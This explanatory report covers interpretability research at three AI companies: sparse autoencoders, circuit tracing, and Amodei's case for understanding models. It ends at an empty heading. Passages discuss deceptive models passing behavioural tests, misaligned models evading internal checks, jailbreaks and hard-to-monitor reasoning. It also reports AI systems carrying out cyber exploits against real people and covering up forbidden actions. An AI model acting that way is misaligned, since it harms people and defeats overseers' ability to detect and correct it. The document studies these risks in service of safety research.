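# Why OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic invest in interpretability, and the case for understanding AI models as well as improving them

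## What interpretability research is and how three companies came to do it

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a trained AI model produces the outputs it does, usually by examining the numbers inside it. Much of their work now concerns large language models, which take in text and produce more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Three companies that build such models also pay teams to study them: Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and the freely downloadable Gemma models; and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

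AI companies need researchers to find out how their own models work because of the way engineers make them. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random. During training, a program runs the network on a huge quantity of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions the network completes "The capital of Texas is" correctly, although no engineer entered that fact or wrote a rule for looking it up. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. OpenAI's *Extracting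 concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts these models with cars, which engineers can assess and repair from the specifications of their parts.

Even OpenAI's engineers, who can print out every weight in GPT-4, lack a translation of those weights into steps that a person could follow. The steps can also be strange. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked out the method only after the network had learned it.

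Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer computations like that one. Researchers in older branches build models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees, or try to identify which parts of an input influenced a particular decision. Mechanistic researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems. By Sharkey and colleagues' demanding standard, someone understands a network if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. Sharkey and colleagues judged in early 2025 that the field was still far from most of its goals.

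### The basic vocabulary

An **activation** is a number that the network computes while it processes an input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every token. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number. A small model that Anthropic studied in 2023 had a layer of 512 neurons, so each token produced 512 activations in that layer.

A **feature** is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of the time. The pattern appeared when the model processed a photograph of the bridge or text about it in English, Japanese, Russian or Greek. Researchers usually think of a list of, say, 512 activations as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and of a feature as a direction in that space. In *Toy Models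 of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a well-known example in which subtracting the numbers that stand for "man" from those for "king", then adding those for "woman", gives those for "queen". There is good evidence that some concepts work this way, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, not all of them do in at least some models.

A **circuit** is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

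A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. To build one for sentiment, they collect passages labelled positive or negative, record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used the simplest kind of probe, which reads a single internal number, on 61 yes-or-no tasks. A successful probe proves that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

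**Steering** partly closes that gap. Researchers add a direction to the activations, or subtract one, and see how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times the highest value they had observed, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. That value is far outside the normal range, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the direction can make the model talk about bridges than that the model normally uses it this way.

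### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't just label each neuron with one concept and trace the connections between them. The leading explanation is **superposition**, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

A layer with two neurons shows how this can work. Every activation pattern is a point on a flat sheet. Two features fit at right angles with no overlap, but suppose there are three: French text (A), computer code (B) and bridges (C). Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

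- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. If only A is present, at strength 1, the stored point is (1, 0). Reading A gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1, which is correct. Reading B gives 1×(−0.5) + 0×0.87 = −0.5, and reading C also gives −0.5. Both should be zero, because neither B nor C is present. These errors are interference, which occurs because the features' directions overlap.

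The network can remove it cheaply. A ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, turns every negative number into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. After the ReLU, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. Trouble begins when features occur together:

| Features present | Stored point | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
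| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two of the features are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, their directions cancel and none can be recovered. So the arrangement works only if features rarely appear together. If each feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in about 0.7% of inputs. If each appears in half of inputs, that rises to 50%. Most concepts are rare; very little text is about any particular bridge, for example.

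Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. With three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best layout is the triangle above, which gives each feature two-thirds of a dimension. They also trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the five were equally important and each active 5% of the time, it arranged them all in a regular pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

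The triangle shows why reading neurons one at a time gives disappointing results. The first neuron's value is the first coordinate, which is 1 for French text and −0.5 for both code and bridges, so someone watching only that neuron could not tell code from bridges.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers who want the features back have to find directions they do not know in advance, and more of them than there are neurons. Since 2023 the usual tool has been the **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the model under study. It has two steps and a training objective:

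f = ReLU(W_e x + b)

x′ = W_d f

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … )

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, for one token. The encoder matrix, W_e, compares x with a large set of learned patterns. The numbers in b determine how strong a match must be to count, and the ReLU turns weaker matches into zeros. The result, f, is a much longer list than x, with one entry per candidate feature. The decoder matrix, W_d, uses only f to produce x′, an approximation of x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and x′ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in f. Researchers call the set of columns a dictionary.

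The squared error ‖x − x′‖² penalizes a bad reconstruction, so it keeps the dictionary faithful to the model. The other term penalizes the total size of f, and λ sets how heavily. In the triangle, the three directions sum to zero, so the decoder can rebuild the point (1, 0) perfectly from f = (1, 0, 0), but also from (2, 1, 1) or (5, 4, 4). The squared error is zero for all three, but their totals are 1, 4 and 13, so the penalty is smallest for (1, 0, 0), which uses only one feature.

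The penalty also shrinks the true values, because any nonzero entry of f increases it. With λ at 0.2, the answer with the lowest loss in the triangle is 0.9, where the right one is 1. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the others to zero. Templeton and colleagues kept the penalty but multiplied each entry in it by the length of its column of W_d. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing anything else, by making every entry of f tiny and every column correspondingly long.

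An autoencoder's loss has no term for meaning. The autoencoder produces numbered directions, which people or other models label later by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. Researchers hope that sparse directions will be understandable. Often they are, but Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to establish that their features faithfully capture what the model computes.

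### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

This kind of work at the three companies traces back to Chris Olah, who pursued it first at Google and then at OpenAI, which he left with Amodei and others to found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei, who concedes that what he saw at the three companies colours his account, calls Olah one of the first to attempt a systematic study of the inside of neural networks. From 2014 to 2020 the research dealt with networks that classify images, and researchers could work out what some of the neurons detected. They found one that detected cars, and traced how it drew on wheel detectors firing in the lower part of the picture. Olah and his collaborators published much of this between March 2020 and April 2021 in a series of articles called *Circuits*.

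Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders made the research central to the new company and focused it on language. The Anthropic team's website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, lists its first papers on language models in December 2021. The team soon found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, and then encountered the mixed-up neurons described above. In June 2022 it tried changing the network's design so that more neurons would correspond to single concepts. The paper on superposition followed in September, and in October 2023 the team used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer model. Commercial models are far more complex, and nobody knew whether the method would work on them.

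OpenAI, meanwhile, had tried to automate the labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what made a neuron activate, then used that description to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The researchers scored each description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. One description, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". OpenAI's larger aim was to automate safety research, so that explanations would improve as models did.

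The results were mostly poor, as the researchers acknowledged. OpenAI's announcement reported that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. The method also did worse on larger models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only 5,203 neurons with an explanation that captured more than half the variation in their activity. Poor results are roughly what one should expect if superposition is real, because the team was asking for short descriptions of neurons that can't be described briefly.

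### Dictionaries for commercial models

Researchers moved up to commercial models in 2024. On May 21, Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries of features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 33,554,432 entries. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the activations rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The features bore little resemblance to individual neurons. For 82% of those checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

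Amodei later described this as finding "over 30 million features", which overstates it. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated across a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million, the figure Gao and colleagues also give. Templeton and colleagues examined only samples of these, which leaves open how many have a clear meaning.

In the same week, Anthropic let the public try the steering experiment for 24 hours. Visitors to its website could talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if asked how to spend ten dollars. Anthropic had changed the model's activations directly while it ran, and stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor trained it on extra text.

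OpenAI followed on June 6 with an autoencoder for GPT-4. It was built by the interpretability group of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised a share of its computing power in 2023. The dictionary had 16 million entries, and changes in the training method kept the dead ones to 7%, so it had more working entries than Anthropic's larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues also measured how much the dictionary missed. When they replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, but that measure compares the drop in performance with the drop from wiping out the layer entirely, which is so large that almost any autoencoder would score well. OpenAI added that many of the features had no clear pattern, and that a full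 map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

Both companies had studied models whose weights are not public, though OpenAI did release its code and a set of autoencoders for the small version of GPT-2. Google DeepMind released more that August. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on every layer and sub-layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and on selected layers of a third, with 27 billion, and released them all for free. They reasoned that the cost of training a full set kept researchers outside industry from doing ambitious work. Google extended the release to the whole Gemma 3 family in 2025 (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

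### Explaining a model and improving it

By the end of 2024, all three companies had spent substantial sums on dictionaries that made no model better at anything. GPT-4 performs much worse with OpenAI's autoencoder inserted into it, but the autoencoder's purpose was to explain the model. Research of this kind succeeds if the explanation is correct. Capability work, the research and engineering meant to make models perform more or harder tasks, succeeds if the model does better, even if nobody knows why. Most progress in AI has come about this way.

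One project can still serve both aims. Sharkey and colleagues list training models better and running them faster among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, along with monitoring models for dangerous behaviour and predicting what they will do in new situations.

Two experiments by Templeton and colleagues show how closely understanding a model and improving it can be related. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activated on computer functions that add numbers. To test whether it represented addition, the researchers forced it on while the model worked through a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum, which supported their interpretation. Another feature activated on mistakes in code, such as misspelled variable names, division by zero, and text where a number should be. When the researchers forced it on, Claude produced an error message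 for a program that had no error. When they forced it strongly negative and gave Claude a faulty program with a prompt for one more line, Claude rewrote the program without the bug. The researchers called this last effect delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt, and it has little advantage over asking the model to fix the bug. Still, for one small program, the intervention that tested the explanation also improved the output.

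## The case for understanding models apart from making them better

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives seven reasons to find out how AI models work, none of which depends on making the models more capable. He has a stake in this, since Anthropic sells models and he uses the essay to recruit researchers. In nearly all the reasons, understanding is a means to another goal, usually safety, so the strength of each depends on how likely looking inside a model is to achieve that goal.

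### Why a deceptive model could pass its tests

Developers mostly look for faults by giving a model tasks and reading its answers. This works for most faults, since a model that is bad at long division gets it wrong whether or not anyone is checking. But Amodei worries that training could unintentionally produce a model that can deceive people and is inclined to seek power. Such a model would have a reason to do well on tests. He compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might provide some information but is unreliable.

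The argument assumes that the model can tell a test from real use, or can behave well until it no longer needs to. It also assumes that researchers could tell this model's activations from those of a model that behaves well for honest reasons. The weights must differ somewhere, because the two models would act differently in at least one situation, but the difference is less certain to appear in the activations before that situation arises. The argument also assumes that training has not made the model's activations, as well as its answers, resemble those of an honest model.

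If all of that holds, Bayes' rule gives the value of an internal check. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned, meaning it has aims its makers did not intend. Out of 1,000 models like it, 100 would be misaligned. Suppose all 1,000 then take a behavioural test that misaligned and aligned models pass equally often, say 98% of the time. Of the 980 that pass, 98 are misaligned, so the share is still 10%. The developer has learned nothing about whether its model is misaligned, and more tests with the same defect would not help.

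An internal check that flags 70% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones does much better. It flags 70 of the 100 misaligned models and 45 of the 900 aligned ones, so about 61% of the flagged models are misaligned. Of the 885 models it does not flag, 30 (3.4%) are misaligned.

These rates are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them:

| Share of misaligned models flagged | Share of aligned models flagged | Chance of misalignment after a flag | Chance of misalignment after no flag |
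|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 61% | 3.4% |
| 70% | 25% | 24% | 4.3% |
| 35% | 5% | 44% | 7.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who does not know the error rates cannot tell which row applies, and so cannot tell whether a flag is good evidence of misalignment or no evidence.

Measuring the rates is hard because researchers need models that they already know to be aligned or misaligned. They can deliberately build misaligned models and count how many the check catches, but ten such models would give only a rough estimate. If the check flagged seven of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. A fault that researchers put into a model may also be easier or harder to detect than one that arose in training.

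Amodei wants developers to use interpretability to test models, like an exam the student has never seen, and other methods to train them. He therefore advises them to be very hesitant about training production models directly on what the tools show, and not to consult the tools too often while deciding how to change a model. In the example, if training penalises whatever sets off the check, a misaligned model may stop setting it off but remain misaligned, which is the situation in the bottom row of the table.

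Repeated checking does similar damage more slowly. Suppose that each time a model is flagged, the developer makes small changes that don't affect its aims and checks it again, up to five checks in all. If each result is independent of the others, a misaligned model has an 83% chance of passing at least once. Almost every aligned model passes too. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 8.5%, whereas passing a single check would have lowered it to 3.4%.

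### Ruling failures out

Even in the top row, 30 of the 100 misaligned models escape detection. Amodei hopes interpretability will do more than improve the chance of catching them. He argues that people who cannot explain a model's behaviour cannot predict it, and so struggle to rule out dangerous behaviour. He also thinks better interpretability could set limits on a model's possible errors. This would matter to banks and operators of safety-critical equipment, who cannot tolerate even a few serious mistakes.

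Showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism is much harder than finding one, because researchers have to know that they haven't overlooked anything. The autoencoders of 2024 fell far short of that, since even Anthropic's largest dictionary could leave up to a third of the variance in the activations unexplained.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that researchers can fully explain a model, even when its parts look readable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his deliberately silly example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Such combinations are hard to check because even the old GPT-2 model whose neurons OpenAI tried to label has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three. *Interpretability Can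 Be Actionable* (2026) describes making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent as a "largely unsolved" problem, even for models whose weights are public.

The strongest form of Amodei's argument about misuse has the same weakness. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to provide something its makers tried to make it withhold, such as help with a biological weapon. Developers now learn of a jailbreak only when somebody finds it. Amodei suggests that looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. To do that, a developer would need to know every route inside the model from a request to a dangerous answer. Blocking many jailbreaks would require less knowledge, because a probe that recognises the subject matter could stop an answer however the user had worded the request. Neither approach would protect a model with public weights, since, as Amodei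 acknowledges, users can remove its guardrails.

He also expects interpretability to reveal what dangerous knowledge a model has. A model that refuses to explain a technique can look the same from the outside as one that lacks the knowledge. Developers can test a version without the usual refusals, so they don't strictly need interpretability to tell the difference. A probe would add most if that version still concealed its knowledge, which would be a form of deception.

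In all of these cases, understanding is a means to safety. A developer who could guarantee good behaviour in some other way would no longer have these reasons to want an explanation, but would still have the reasons that follow.

### Evidence for sceptics and explanations for customers

In April 2025, Amodei thought nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI models in realistic conditions. Researchers had experiments in which models lied after somewhat artificial training, and theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others found laughable. He sympathised with both reactions. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence, because researchers could use it to catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

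Evidence has since begun to come from models' behavior. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published by Anthropic in December, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. People could detect these problems without reading the models' activations, and used interpretability afterwards to investigate them. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act that way. A break-in caused by a misunderstood instruction needs a different remedy from one the model knew was forbidden.

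So the argument is now more modest: interpretability is a way to settle disputes about causes. This still works only if sceptics accept the findings. Someone who wasn't persuaded by theory may be just as unpersuaded by a direction in a model's activations that researchers have labelled "deception", since the label depends on their judgement of the texts that activate it. If researchers did agree on a reliable method, people would also have to accept its reassuring results, so a thorough search that found nothing should lower their estimate of the danger.

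There is also a legal argument for understanding models. Amodei points out that some lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage assessments, because the law requires them to explain their decisions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites the explainability requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It also cites Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people and requires safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

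This is a reason to fund interpretability only if the law requires the kind of explanation that interpretability provides. An applicant refused a mortgage probably wants to know whether the problem was her income or a missed payment, and what would have changed the result. A list of active features may not answer that. The lender could also use a decision tree that anyone can read. The argument is therefore strongest where a large model makes much better decisions than a readable one, and where researchers can turn its internal workings into reasons that a customer would recognise. The aim of such work is to earn trust, or at least to comply with the law, and it also gives companies that sell models a way into new markets.

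### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The argument from science starts with models that have learned something people don't know. Amodei mentions models that predict DNA and protein sequences well but give biologists no insight into the patterns behind the predictions. The most direct attempt to extract such knowledge from a model and teach it to people involves chess.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network still learned to represent many familiar human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for unfamiliar ones.

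Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on the one it rates best. The researchers recorded the network's activations along the chosen continuation (z⁺) and along worse ones that it had considered (z⁻). They then looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

The dot stands for the same calculation used to read features in the triangle. A direction that satisfies the condition represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives do. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to focus on ideas the system had learned late.

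Most of the directions were useless, and the researchers filtered them in two ways. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished one, trained it on positions that exemplified a concept, and tested it on other positions of the same kind. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For those that worked, the early version learned faster from the concept's positions than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers also filtered for novelty. They compared activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with activations on the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if the AlphaZero set allowed a better reconstruction of it. That removed another 27.1%.

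Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles built from 13 of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
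| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's new position weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. On puzzles from that concept, the same grandmaster went from none out of four to two out of four.

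The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a failure with a concept about playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards. The researchers suspect that people and AlphaZero prioritise some considerations, such as the king's safety, differently.

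The published average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation for eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles gives at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by less than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The experiment on people lacked a second group that studied random AlphaZero positions, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment on the weak version of AlphaZero included that comparison.

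It is also unclear how much the internals contributed. The researchers used activations to choose and group the lessons, but the grandmasters saw only positions and moves. People have learned from superhuman play in that way before. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that human Go players improved after seeing unconventional strategies from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. Using activations to choose lessons could well be valuable, since nobody has time to study everything AlphaZero does, but the chess study does not show that people learn more from lessons chosen this way.

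The researchers could not fully put the concepts into words, either. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether someone understands a machine's concept by asking them where it applies in new examples. By that standard, the grandmasters' results are indirect evidence of understanding, because a player can find the right move without recognising what it has in common with the other right moves.

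This argument comes closest to supporting understanding for its own sake, but it supports understanding chess or biology rather than the model, which just happens to contain the knowledge.

### Moral status and the right to know

Amodei gives less space to whether an AI model could have experiences that matter morally. He thinks models probably don't deserve moral consideration if they turn out to be superficial pattern-matchers, but computations similar to those in animal or human brains might be evidence that they do. If people ever take the possibility seriously enough to act, they would also need a way to find out how a model is faring. The model's own reports would not be enough, because developers might accidentally train it to say it is fine when it isn't.

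That last step repeats the argument about deception, except that the model is now the one at risk. But an internal check for suffering would be much harder to validate than one for misalignment. Researchers can deliberately train a model to pursue a hidden aim and test whether the check detects it. They have no model that they know is suffering or know is not, so they can't measure how often a check for suffering would miss it or report it wrongly. The argument also needs a philosophical premise about which kinds of computation matter, which interpretability research can't supply. The research could still keep people from basing their arguments on a wrong picture of what the model computes.

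Amodei's essay ends by claiming that people "deserve to understand" what they have made before it transforms their lives. This seems to be the only place where he values understanding AI models apart from its uses. He also calls the present ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which is doubtful. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people knew for a long time that steam engines worked without knowing how, and that the effort to find out produced thermodynamics. Someone injured by a bursting boiler had a complaint against its owner, but it would be odd to complain about the missing science as well. Amodei's better reason is that future AI systems will act with great autonomy and be central to the economy and national security. People can reasonably demand an account of decisions that govern their lives, even when the decisions are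 good. That demand resembles the mortgage applicant's claim on a larger scale, and it concerns trust and legitimacy more than curiosity.

### Why the timing matters

Steam engines ran for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of their theory in 1824. Amodei thinks researchers will not have that long to understand AI. In April 2025 he wrote that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models between 2030 and 2035.

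On those dates, the tools for diagnosing powerful AI would arrive three to nine years after the AI itself. Amodei proposes controls on chip exports to China partly to gain time. He thinks they could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. That would not close the gap by itself. Anthropic has a more ambitious goal for 2027, and Amodei also stresses that partial progress helps.

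Other researchers also had low expectations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that only 20% of 912 surveyed researchers thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The forecast is now old, and it concerns users rather than specialists with access to the weights.

The timing argument rests on three premises. The first is that mistakes with very powerful systems would be hard to reverse; otherwise, developers could apply the tools later. The second is that methods developed on today's models will carry over to their successors. The third, which is open to question, is that doing the research now is better than waiting for AI to do it. Nick Cammarata worked on OpenAI's attempt to label GPT-2's neurons, which succeeded for only 1.7% of them. Now at the startup Goodfire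 and using modern AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. If he is right, better models are making the work easier. But even this success came seven years after GPT-2's release in 2019, and researchers who rely on AI for explanations need some way to check them.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL made a similar case in 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that human understanding of AI is shrinking and that the two researchers warn of a "narrowing window" in which to understand it. They argue that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, which takes people further from the process, while the systems get better at modelling people, including their fears and need to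 belong.

Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence, since researchers know more about the inside of language models than they did in 2022. It is more plausible that the gap between what models can do and what people can explain has widened. The part about modelling people also strengthens Amodei's argument about deception, because a system that predicts its examiners' reactions well is better able to give them the answers they want.

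Lindsey provides more specific evidence that the window could be closing. Developers can often follow a model's thinking by reading the text it writes before it answers. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may therefore be losing one of their easier ways to find out whether a model is hiding something, though neither finding shows that one is. Nobody has established the error rates of the internal checks that would replace reading this text.

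## Anthropic's position: map the model broadly and use the results in safety reviews

Amodei hopes interpretability will one day work like a brain scan. A single scan of a new model would have a good chance of finding many different problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that jailbreaks exploit. The developer would then retrain the model and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease and later to see whether a drug is working. Amodei thinks such scans will probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

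The alternative is to build a separate detector for each problem. A probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception, so someone must first think of the problem and work out what it looks like. Researchers with a broad enough picture of the model could notice a problem that nobody had anticipated. But they would have to understand far more of the model, including much that has nothing to do with safety.

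In April 2025, Amodei gave two dates for this hope. Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that a reliable diagnostic for even very advanced AI would exist within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. The two dates are compatible because detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is easier than building a mature diagnostic for later models. But he bet only on the later date. He also did not list the problems or specify a detection rate, so people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic has met the 2027 goal.

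### Tracing one answer through the model

Much of Amodei's confidence came from circuit tracing, which Anthropic had published a month earlier. The dictionaries of 2024 listed concepts that a model can represent, but did not show how it gets from a question to an answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude could reach the same answer, Austin, either by first working out that the state is Texas or by directly associating Dallas and capitals with Austin.

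*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method that can tell these apart. Language models alternate between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The method first replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate them. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has a dictionary of features, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. Each feature can also contribute to the output of every later layer, which makes the circuits much simpler.

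In tests on a small model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time, so the researchers tailor it to a single prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as unexplained error terms, and fix attention at the values it had in the original model. On that prompt, the tailored version gives exactly the same output as the original.

Next, they draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the answer. With attention fixed, each influence is a simple product:

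influence = activation of the source feature × strength of its connection to the target

The influences on a feature add up to its activation, provided the total is above a threshold. With invented numbers, the part of the Dallas graph that leads to "Austin" might look like this:

| Source feature | Activation | Connection to "Austin" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| "capital" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
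| "Dallas", directly | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

Here "Texas" supplies 6 of the 10 points in favour of "Austin", so the model mostly reaches its answer through the state. If it relied on a direct association, "Dallas" would have a much larger influence. Real graphs can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use an algorithm that removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then have to interpret the remaining nodes, often hundreds of them.

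Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model, because the substitute could reach the same answer in a different way. They strengthen or weaken a feature's direction in the model's activations and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the invented example, removing "Texas" should take away most of the support for "Austin". If Claude still answered "Austin" just as confidently, the graph would be wrong about Claude. Across the prompts they tested, Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects generally matched their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

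In one of their own examples, a model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to "DAG". "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it acts mainly through attention, and their method does not explain why attention moves information where it does. In May 2025, Anthropic released free software for drawing these graphs on open models, and cautioned in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs reveal a model's steps only partially.

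A graph explains one answer to one prompt, but a check-up has to reveal what a model would do on prompts nobody has tried. Amodei acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that a model probably contains millions.

### From maps to applications

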